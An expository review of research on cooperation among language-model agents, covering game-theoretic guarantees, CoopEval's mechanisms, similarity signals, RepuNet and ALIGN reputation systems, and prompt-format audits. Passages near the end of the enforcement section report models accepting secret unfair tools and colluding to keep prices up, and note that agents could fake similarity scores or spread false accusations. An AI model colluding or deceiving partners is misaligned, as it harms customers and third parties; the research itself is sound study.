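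The proofs all use a version of the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, two such players each earn 2 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 10 points in total. A player who defects at the start gets 3 points, then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the continuation probability is at least one half. The threat to defect forever is credible, because a player who expects its partner to defect forever can do no better than to defect as well.

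In mediation, the trigger is part of the mediator's rule, and the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. In contracting, players cooperate under the agreed contract and go back to defecting if the others choose or sign anything else.

Reputation needs the longer histories because an agent that punishes a known cheat by defecting is following the strategy, but a record of only its own actions shows just the defection. The richer record lets a later partner check whom the agent was punishing and why. With the simpler record, only a Nash equilibrium has been proven. The same weaker guarantee applies to repetition and reputation when agents see a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiments. Three rounds are still enough to deter a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma, since a defector gains 1 point and then loses 1 point in each of the next three rounds, for an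 expected later loss of 1.95 points.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else will defect forever, an agent loses points by cooperating. If another player refuses every contract, signing one changes nothing, and if the other player always defects, delegating to the mediator above earns the same 1 point as defecting. Universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so only an experiment can show which equilibrium the models reach.

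### What the models did

The game columns below show the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game, rescaled to a common range of 0 to 1. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more take a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
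|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, richer histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, simpler histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

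Because the models and their instructions stayed the same, these differences support the view that rules matter a great deal. They also show that a theoretical guarantee is a poor predictor of results in practice, since mechanisms that can all support full cooperation in theory ranged from 0.227 to 0.801.

Nearly all of contracting's lead over mediation comes from the three-player public goods game. In the other three games, the two scores are within 0.05 of each other. Mediators were harder to design for three players, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good one. Of the contracts models proposed for the public goods game, 94% made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. A group also needs only one good proposal, because a weak model can vote for a contract it could not have written.

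Under contracting, the average payoff can be high even when payoffs are divided unequally. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude's result varied widely over the three repetitions, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result shows that an agent can sign a contract that leaves it worse off.

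GPT-5.2 classified the reasons the models gave for their decisions. The most common reasons under every mechanism were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The models hardly ever mentioned fairness or social norms. This fits the claim that they cooperated because the rules made it profitable.

Selection among users had the opposite effect from that in Willis and colleagues' large groups. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection removed models that handled the mechanism badly, and the average rose to at least 0.992. In the public goods game with repetition, the score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. Copying high earners therefore spreads whatever behavior the rules reward, which may be cooperation.

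However, those near-perfect scores come from a narrow test. Selection ran separately for each game and mechanism and chose among only six general-purpose models, so no agent built to exploit the survivors could enter. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the same test on reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on a changing series of partners rather than a fixed group.

### Why reputation did badly

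The reputation scores are the most surprising result, since online markets rely heavily on records of past conduct. In the reputation games, models expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, so good conduct earned little reward. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, which meant a single defection could lead to more.

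Extra information made matters worse. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the difference depends on how easily a model can turn a mechanism into a decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright, and a mediator reduces the choice to whether to delegate. But with a reputation record, the agent must interpret a branching history, predict what it means for the next round and decide how to respond. The agents also had no way to agree on a norm, such as whether defecting against a cheat counts as bad conduct.

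Longer time horizons did not help either, although they should have if agents were weighing the future as the theorem assumes. With the simpler histories, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.54 when the probability of another round was 0.7, and 1.32 when it was 0.9. The paper offers no firm explanation.

Random rematching also makes reputation less useful. An agent that meets a partner with a bad record has to play anyway, so it can punish that partner only by defecting. That defection goes on its own record, where the next partner may misread it. In the public goods game, defecting also harms the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. An agent that could refuse to play would avoid both problems. The low scores are therefore evidence against reputation under forced, random matching, but not necessarily when agents can choose partners.

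### Telling agents that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each player in a two-player prisoner's dilemma that the other's decision-making was similar to its own by a stated percentage, from 0% to 100%. They tested nine models with this mechanism, which changes neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds.

An agent that takes the score as the probability that its partner will make the same choice has a reason to cooperate. Let s be that probability, and suppose the partner otherwise defects. Then the expected payoffs are

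- cooperate: 2s
- defect: 1

Cooperation is better when s is above 50%. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether a rational player should reason this way. The argument holds under evidential decision theory, where a player's choice counts as evidence about what a similar agent will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice does not cause the other agent to do anything.

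Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score, reasoning that defection was best whatever its partner did. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, the calculated threshold fell to 20%, and when they raised it to 10, the threshold fell to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then reached almost full cooperation at scores of 10% to 30%.

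In a public goods game with n players and a multiplier k, the same theory gives a threshold of (n − k) / (k × (n − 1)). With a multiplier of 2, the threshold is 33% for four players and 49% for 64, so group size should matter little. But even with three players, a multiplier of 1.5 and a threshold of 50%, only Gemini cooperated at high rates. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did not cooperate.

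A more serious weakness is that models may cooperate even when the score is meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have nothing to do with how an agent decides. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to these scores as they did to real measures of similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them but still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could therefore invent a high score, persuade its partner to cooperate, and then defect.

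When the researchers used real similarity scores, based on how often two models agreed on personality or moral questions, pairs achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With difficult exam questions, on which the models agreed less often, they achieved only about 2%. Kundu and colleagues rank the 72% result just above mediation, but they are comparing a score from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, contracting, mediation and repetition all scored higher than 72%. Even this comparison is approximate, because the two studies used somewhat different models.

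### Larger groups, enforcement and outsiders

The most obvious gap in this evidence is group size. CoopEval's games all have two or three players, while the worst results for cooperation come from groups of 64. The theorem covers any number of players, though, and some contracts should work well in large groups. In a public goods game, a player always gains less than one unit by keeping their unit, so a fine of one unit, shared among the other players, makes contributing worthwhile whether the group has 4 members or 64.

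Getting everyone to sign a contract is harder in larger groups. If each agent has an independent 95% chance of signing, a group of three will have a contract 86% of the time, and a group of 64 less than 4% of the time. The operator of a service could make the fine a condition of access, but agents would then be following a regulation rather than a contract they had chosen. Repetition hasn't solved the problem of size either, since Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 rarely cooperated over repeated rounds of the public goods game. This doesn't directly conflict with CoopEval's result, because Willis and colleagues' programs knew which round was the last and CoopEval's agents never did.

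CoopEval also tests only one or two versions of each mechanism. Some of the success of mediation and contracting may come from the voting procedure, and reputation might work better with a shared norm or a simple rating instead of a history. Tewolde accepts this and describes the ranking as a starting point rather than a final judgment on whole families of mechanisms. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each version, listing its requirements, its theoretical guarantees, how it performed and how it failed.

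Contracting also assumes perfect enforcement. In CoopEval, the software sees every action and transfers the points automatically. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, study enforcement when agents negotiate the terms in conversation. Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares, and each needs chips that the other holds. In one version, an agent can promise chips for its partner's later moves and then withhold them. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that negotiated contracts could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

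Those contracts also depended on an outside enforcer. For one type, a program transferred the promised chips, and an agent that could not pay received a score of zero. For another, a separate language model reread the negotiation at every turn and ruled on whether the agreement covered the move. On a real service, somebody would have to identify the agents, observe their conduct, interpret the terms and collect the payment. The anonymous assistants on the shared API could not do this themselves, but the service's operator might be able to. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that payments between players are often impossible. Mediation avoids payments, but agents must be able to trust the mediator to follow its published rule.

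The last objection is that cooperation among agents may be collusion against everyone else. In the traveler's dilemma, one of CoopEval's games, two competing sellers set prices and score 1 when both charge the maximum. The models' score of 0.71 with contracts measures how well they kept prices up, but the game includes no payoff for the customers who would pay those prices. With a shared budget or fishery, defection mostly harms the players themselves, so a high score is better evidence of a good outcome.

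Models do not reliably refuse to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) reports that in four-player games, ten of twelve models accepted secret tools at least 98% of the time, despite being told the tools were unfair to other players. Enforceable contracts could make such alliances more stable, and similarity scores could help their members find one another.

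Tewolde and colleagues recognise the danger and advise caution in applying their results. Kundu and colleagues recommend safeguards against collusion wherever agents receive similarity signals. Tewolde adds that tests should record who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it, and his group is now studying whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without making it easier to harm third parties.

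## The case that choosing partners sustains cooperation

Contracts and mediators work only if somebody enforces them. The third view is that agents can cooperate without an enforcer if each can choose its partners. A defector gains only when a cooperator interacts with it, so defectors lose their advantage once cooperators avoid them. Users who copy whichever strategy earns more would then spread cooperation instead of reducing it.

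### How much assortment cooperation needs

In the donation game, a player who helps a partner loses c and the partner gains b, where b is larger than c. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* describes this game as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. When b = 2 and c = 1, each payoff is one point lower than the corresponding payoff in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

A cooperator pays c in every game and receives b when its partner also cooperates. A defector pays nothing and receives b when its partner cooperates. Their average payoffs are

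- cooperator: b × P(meet cooperator | cooperator) − c
- defector: b × P(meet cooperator | defector)

Cooperators therefore earn more when

P(meet cooperator | cooperator) − P(meet cooperator | defector) > c / b

The left-hand side is the assortment. With b = 2 and c = 1, it must be more than one half.

Under random matching in a large population, assortment is zero and cooperators always earn c less than defectors. Adding cooperators raises both groups' average payoffs but doesn't narrow this gap. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0 on average and defectors earn 1. If 90% cooperate, cooperators earn 0.8 and defectors earn 1.8.

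Now suppose that cooperators can refuse defectors, though they don't always recognise them. Half the population cooperates, and anyone whom a partner refuses draws again until somebody accepts:

| Share of defectors refused | P(meet cooperator), cooperator | P(meet cooperator), defector | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
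| 67% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperators come out ahead if they refuse more than two thirds of the defectors they meet. If a refusal leaves both agents with nothing from that meeting, the threshold is still two thirds when half the population cooperates, but it rises to 91% when only one agent in ten does. When cooperators are rare, each one meets mostly defectors and loses a unit to every defector it fails to recognise, so refusal is better at protecting existing cooperation than at helping it start.

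The condition also assumes that the benefit of helping is the same whatever others do, which is not true of the collective-risk game. Imitation could favour fair-share contributors even in Huynh and colleagues' randomly formed groups, so assortment is not always necessary in a game with a threshold.

### Choosing, refusing, leaving and rewiring

Partner selection covers several powers, which require different information:

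| Power | What the agent can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Pick a partner from several candidates | How each candidate has behaved |
| Refusing | Turn down a proposed partner | How that one agent has behaved |
| Leaving | End a relationship that has already begun | How its present partner has treated it |
| Rewiring | Cut one tie in a network and form another | How its present partner has behaved, and preferably something about the replacement |

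Cooperators need to be able to refuse partners as well as choose them, because defectors want cooperative partners too. If nobody can refuse, a defector can pick out the cooperators and exploit them. Refusal prevents this, but only if an agent knows something about a stranger before they interact.

Leaving requires the least information, but an agent that leaves one defector may end up with another. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) had people play a prisoner's dilemma while moving around a grid, and found that mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds because the people at their edges stopped tolerating defection.

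The researchers contrast this with earlier experiments in which people rewired their ties deliberately. A simulation in *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (Abián, Bernad and colleagues, 2026) shows how deliberate cutting can produce assortment. Its agents drop ties when they have too many, starting with the partners that have defected most often. Once cooperation took hold, agreeable agents became more connected to one another.

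*Know Thy Neighbor* reports that cooperation in changing networks can suffer when information about other people is costly. An AI agent might have to spend tokens or time checking a partner's record, which could lead it to skip the check.

### Theory and experiments with people

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, built a model in which individuals copy the strategies of neighbours who do better and try to replace their ties to defectors. In earlier models, cooperators could compete if each individual interacted with only a few others. In this model, they could also win in more densely connected networks, eliminating defectors when the ratio of the speed of tie changes to that of strategy changes was above a critical value. If strategies change faster than ties, a cooperator may copy a prosperous defector before replacing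 the tie to it.

That ratio could favour AI agents, because an assistant could drop a partner after one bad exchange, while its user might keep the same assistant for months. But defectors can move quickly too. *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* modelled individuals whose speed in adjusting their ties could evolve, and found an arms race in which defectors became faster than cooperators. Cooperators settled into long relationships, while defectors had partners who never wanted to keep them. Because defectors kept moving, cooperators could not eliminate them.

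Experiments with people support the idea that how quickly players can change partners matters. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, found that cooperation persisted when players could change their ties often. It declined when the network was fixed, when the experimenters reshuffled it at random, and when players could change ties only slowly.

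*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* examines how behaviour spread in an experiment of this kind. In relatively fixed networks, both cooperation and defection spread between neighbours. In more changeable networks, defection still spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. The researchers suggest they did this to attract new partners. Cooperation can grow this way even when no neighbour is already cooperating or prospering from it, a possibility that payoff-biased imitation leaves out.

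Whether choosing partners sustains cooperation may depend on how cooperative people already are. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then placed them in networks made up entirely of one type or half of each. Being able to change partners raised cooperation only among the prosocial participants. If the same is true of AI agents, choosing partners will help those with some inclination to cooperate but do little for a population of egoists.

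Most of this work uses pairwise games, but *Picky losers and carefree winners prevail in collective risk dilemmas with partner selection* (Fernando Santos, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2020) studied groups that needed a minimum number of contributors. In an experiment with people and robots, people preferred cooperative partners only after their previous group had failed. In an evolutionary model by the same researchers, this habit was an advantage, because individuals who always insist on cooperators miss out on groups that would have succeeded anyway, and individuals who accept everyone are easy to exploit. The habit also needs little monitoring, since agents have to check one another's records only after a failure.

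### How selfish learners came to cooperate

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested whether agents trained only to maximise their own reward would learn to cooperate if they could choose partners. The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, so cooperation needed an assortment of only one third.

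At the start of each round, every agent saw the other agents' last moves, picked a partner and played one game with it. A chosen agent could not refuse, and any number of agents could choose the same partner. Each agent had one neural network for picking partners and another for playing. Picking brought no reward of its own, so an agent could learn whom to pick only from the payoffs of the games that followed. Agents also chose at random 10% of the time when picking and 5% of the time when playing, which let them discover alternatives.

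Since agents saw only one past move, they had four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite. The partner had often made that move against other agents, so tit-for-tat here means treating a partner as it has treated others.

Over 14 runs, cooperation emerged in four stages:

1. For about the first 2,500 training episodes, agents picked partners almost blindly. Cooperating did not attract partners, so nearly all agents learned to defect.
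2. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them. Cooperators received far more approaches than defectors, and a few of those approaches came from other cooperators.
3. After about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected, and exploitation fell steeply. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game.
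4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions ended in mutual cooperation, with tit-for-tat more widespread than at any earlier stage.

With random matching, the same kind of agents quickly learned to defect, and cooperation never recovered. This is good evidence that partner selection caused the cooperation, because the game and the learning method did not change.

The second stage confirms that choosing partners can by itself make exploitation worse. The agents could not refuse, and cooperation grew only when they began to retaliate during play. But an agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round and attracted fewer partners, the same problem agents faced in CoopEval's reputation games. In the third stage, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they kept clean records while others punished defectors.

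The outcome also depended on how often the agents chose at random. When they did so too rarely, they never reached cooperation, even after twice as many episodes. Too much randomness moved them through the stages faster, but they ended up cooperating less.

Reputation without partner selection seems less effective for such learners. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Anastassacos and others in which learning agents had public reputation labels in a donation game. Cooperation emerged only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra internal reward.

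### RepuNet: reputation, gossip and cutting ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built RepuNet, a system that leaves these judgements to language models. It had 20 agents per round, running on GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation, scores it, and then decides whether to form, keep or cut a tie to that partner.

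An agent can also gossip about the encounter to a listener of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation, and updates its view of the absent agent. The listener can then cut any existing tie to that agent. Gossip cannot create a tie between agents that have never met.

The researchers tested three scenarios, with five runs of each:

- Prisoner's dilemma: the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.
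- Voluntary participation: residents decided whether to join a programme to cut their electricity use, and could change their minds every five rounds.
- Investment: a trustee proposed how to split the proceeds, the investor's money doubled if the investor accepted, and the trustee then kept to the agreement or broke it.

These are the cooperation rates over the last five rounds:

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Participation | Investment |
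|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents with good reputations formed clusters, and those with poor reputations became isolated. Gossip added little, perhaps because most of it was praise, which helps agents find cooperators but not identify defectors. About 90% of gossip was positive in the participation scenario, where the researchers measured its tone.

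Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, object that RepuNet starts with altruists. In the prisoner's dilemma, prompts described ten of the 20 agents as altruistic and cooperative and the other ten as self-interested. Cooperation is much easier to protect when half the population is disposed to cooperate from the start than when cooperators are rare.

The altruists cannot account for the whole result. If all 20 agents made the same number of choices, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time for the overall rate to reach 93%, even if every altruist always cooperated. Without RepuNet, the altruists cooperated in at most 18% of their choices. Something in the system changed the behaviour of both kinds of agent, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it would have worked without the altruists.

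Ren and colleagues did not isolate partner selection either. They removed reputations, gossip or both, but did not test a version in which agents kept their reputations and met at random. Agents may have cooperated to avoid losing partners, or because they had just read a favourable description of their current partner. The instructions also told agents to judge reputations by trustworthiness and helpfulness, so the agents did not have to work out what counted as good conduct.

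RepuNet's agents could choose and drop partners, but they had limited power to refuse them. Ties ran in one direction, so an agent that cut a tie removed the other agent from its own list of potential partners but stayed on the other agent's list. Ren and colleagues do not describe a step at which an agent could turn down another agent that approached it.

### ALIGN: public gossip among self-interested agents

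Zhu and colleagues designed their own system, ALIGN, to work without altruists. Every agent's prompt describes it as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. After each encounter, the recipient posts a public message about what its partner did, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Messages can be false, and agents also remember their own experiences.

The main test was a donation game with nine per-round agents, b = 5 and c = 1. The software paired agents at random, no pair met twice, and each agent alternated between donor and recipient. Donors could withhold help from a recipient with a bad reputation, but they could not refuse the pairing or choose another partner.

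Cooperation can still be worthwhile under these rules. Suppose that donors help everyone except those whom a message has accused of defecting. An agent with a clean record then alternates between losing c as a donor and gaining b as a recipient. Let γ be the weight it puts on a payoff one turn later. Starting as a donor, its expected total is (γb − c) / (1 − γ²), while an agent that defects gets 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when γ is at least c / b. That threshold is 0.2 in this game, and the experiments set γ at 0.99.

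The ratio c / b is also the threshold for assortment, for a similar reason. Gossip changes who will help an agent, though not whom it meets. A good record raises the agent's chance of receiving help from 0 to 1, which has the same effect on payoffs as meeting only cooperators, apart from the delay.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a prisoner's dilemma version, with the same b and c but five agents who moved simultaneously. These are the cooperation rates when the prompt told agents that the game would continue indefinitely:

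| Model | Donation game, no gossip | Donation game, gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, no gossip | Prisoner's dilemma, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 0% | 94% | 0% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 5% | 23% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0% | 17% |
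| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 49% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model in both games, although LLaMA 4 Maverick's gain was close to zero in the second. When the prompt gave a fixed number of rounds, most models defected even with gossip, as theory predicts for selfish players.

High cooperation in this test is weak evidence that a norm would last, because each agent made only four decisions about whether to help in the donation game and four decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. The donation game lasted 36 rounds, one for each possible pair of the nine agents, so each agent met each of the others once.

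ALIGN held up fairly well against bad actors. Agents gave less and less help to an agent that always defected and posted nothing. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers.

These results challenge any general conclusion from CoopEval that reputation works badly among strangers who meet at random. However, ALIGN's game was easier, because help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval. The two studies also used mostly different models. ALIGN's agents could read another agent's verdict on a player's conduct instead of a bare record of moves, which may also have mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number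 was good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages.

But ALIGN's success supports partner selection only indirectly. If withholding help is enough to sustain cooperation, agents may not need to choose their partners.

Buyers in another ALIGN experiment could refuse to buy. Six sellers each chose whether to supply high or low quality, and six buyers each chose whether to order a customised product, order a standard one or buy nothing. With public reviews, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied high quality 99% of the time, up from 11%. GPT-4o Mini did so only 13% of the time, up from 0%, and its total payoffs barely changed.

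Even this experiment provides little evidence about refusal. A buyer earned 0 by walking away and 1 by ordering the standard product from the worst possible seller, so it never made sense to refuse. The risk of losing the more profitable customised orders disciplined sellers instead. It is also unclear how much choice buyers had, because the researchers describe them as selecting a seller, but according to the prompts, the software matches them.

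### When leaving is free

Freedom to leave can empty a game instead of improving it. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled players who could cooperate, defect or exit. The payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. If either player exits, both receive a fixed amount σ between 0 and 1. Let q be the probability that a partner who stays will cooperate. A player who meets such a partner expects

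- cooperate: 2q − 1
- defect: 2q
- exit: σ

Defecting still beats cooperating at every value of q, and exiting beats defecting when q is below σ / 2. The exit option therefore limits what defectors can take from others, but it does not give cooperators better partners. In the basic version of this game, strategies tend to cycle, with defectors displacing cooperators, players who exit displacing defectors, and cooperators then returning.

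Song and Han added a stage in which players could first make a non-binding commitment, and simulated a population of 100 players who imitated one another. The option to exit made players more willing to commit, because they could still leave. But cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as committing reduced a player's payoff even slightly. Exit became more common as σ rose.

Rewards could restore cooperation. When the exit payoff was 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 for players who committed and then cooperated was enough to make it widespread. When players who committed and then left could also claim the reward, some collected it without playing. This more flexible rule could still produce higher total payoffs if leaving was valuable enough. Under either rule, somebody has to fund and administer the rewards, so cooperation again depends on the kind of outside institution that partner selection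 was meant to replace.

The model's players are not language models, and they know nothing about a partner's past. Exit also ends the interaction without letting a player move to a better partner. The result is therefore a serious objection to relying on exit alone, but a much weaker objection to letting agents refuse known defectors and find other partners.

### Shared resources and large populations

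Avoiding a defector is harder on the API that many assistants share. In a pairwise game, a cooperator can avoid one defector without harming anybody else, but an assistant that shares capacity with 63 others cannot stop sharing with one heavy user while keeping the other 62. It can leave the service, which punishes the considerate users along with the heavy one. The operator can exclude the heavy user, but that changes the rules. Partner selection would help more if assistants could choose among several smaller pools and each pool could turn applicants away.

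Size also makes reputations harder to learn. In a population of 20, an agent can meet every other agent in 19 games, but in a population of 512, like the one that Willis and colleagues simulated, 19 games would cover less than 4% of the others. Agents would have to rely almost entirely on reports from strangers, and a defector with a bad reputation could return under a new name unless the service kept identities fixed. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that choosing partners can sustain cooperation in both large and small populations, but it is about people. The experiments with RepuNet and ALIGN used at most 20 agents.

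Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems could also lead to unfair ostracism. Letting agents refuse partners makes a false accusation harder to undo. Under random matching, an agent with an undeserved bad reputation keeps meeting new partners and can show them that the report was wrong, but it cannot do this if everyone refuses to deal with it.

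## The case that measured cooperation reflects the prompt

The sceptical view rejects an assumption shared by the first three views, that a cooperation rate is evidence of how agents are disposed to act. Many features of a prompt have nothing to do with the game's incentives, such as the names of the two actions, the layout of the instructions and the size of the numbers. If trivial changes to these features move cooperation as much as new rules or new partners do, a rate measured with one prompt reflects that prompt as much as the model. Training data also contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that recognises the game may reproduce what people usually write about it, and its choices would then be weak evidence of how it would act on a shared server when the task is not described as a dilemma.

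### The format of a persona

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a robustness audit, which repeats an experiment while changing one feature that should not matter. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both had the persona of a strategic participant who maximises its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its choices when the prompt gave this persona in plain prose, but in only 23.0% when the prompt gave it as a bulleted list. Each figure comes from 30 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 62 to 88 percentage points, so noise between runs cannot explain it.

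An earlier position paper by the same researchers, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), reports a gap of 76 points. It uses the same game, personas and models, and its figures for each model are within about a point of the later ones. The two papers are therefore best counted as one experiment rather than a result and its replication.

The list also changed the wording of the prose. It left out "You are a strategic participant" and made "stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. A third version allows a cleaner comparison with the list, because it put the same four phrases into a two-column table with labels such as "Goal". With the table, GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time, 74 points more than with the list, though only the layout and a few labels differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally with the list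 and the table, and 36 points less than with the prose, so the change of wording probably affected it more than the layout did.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the actions in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points over the standard description. The largest difference between any two descriptions was 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing how the prompt presented past rounds changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no statistically reliable effect on the other three models.

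The audit has its own weaknesses. A rise of 19.3 points requires a starting rate of 80.7% or less, yet the same prose persona produced 98.2% in the format comparison. Either another setting differed between the two comparisons, or the same prompt gave very different results. The software also recorded a defection whenever it twice failed to read an agent's reply, so a format that made replies harder to read would have appeared less cooperative.

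### Whether interaction amplifies the effect

A small change in one agent's behaviour could grow as its partner reacts to it. To test this, Ye and colleagues first had each model play against four fixed programs: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. They measured how far a new persona format moved cooperation against each program, ignored the direction, and averaged the four sizes. They then compared this average with the change when two copies of the model played each other. These are the changes in percentage points, relative to the prose persona:

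| Model | List, fixed programs | List, each other | Table, fixed programs | Table, each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction magnified the effect of the list for three models, but it also hid most of the effect of the table for GPT-5.2 and Claude. A model tested only with copies of itself can therefore look robust even when its behaviour towards other partners has changed a lot.

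However, the comparison may not isolate interaction. According to the position paper, GPT-5.2 agents with the table persona earned 2.00 points a round more than those with the prose persona when the opponent always cooperated. Cooperating with that opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the table agents must have defected from the first round. If two table agents did the same when playing each other, they would have defected in at least one round of ten, but they cooperated about 97% of the time. Agents make their first choice before any interaction, so something besides the partner's behavior must have differed between the two settings.

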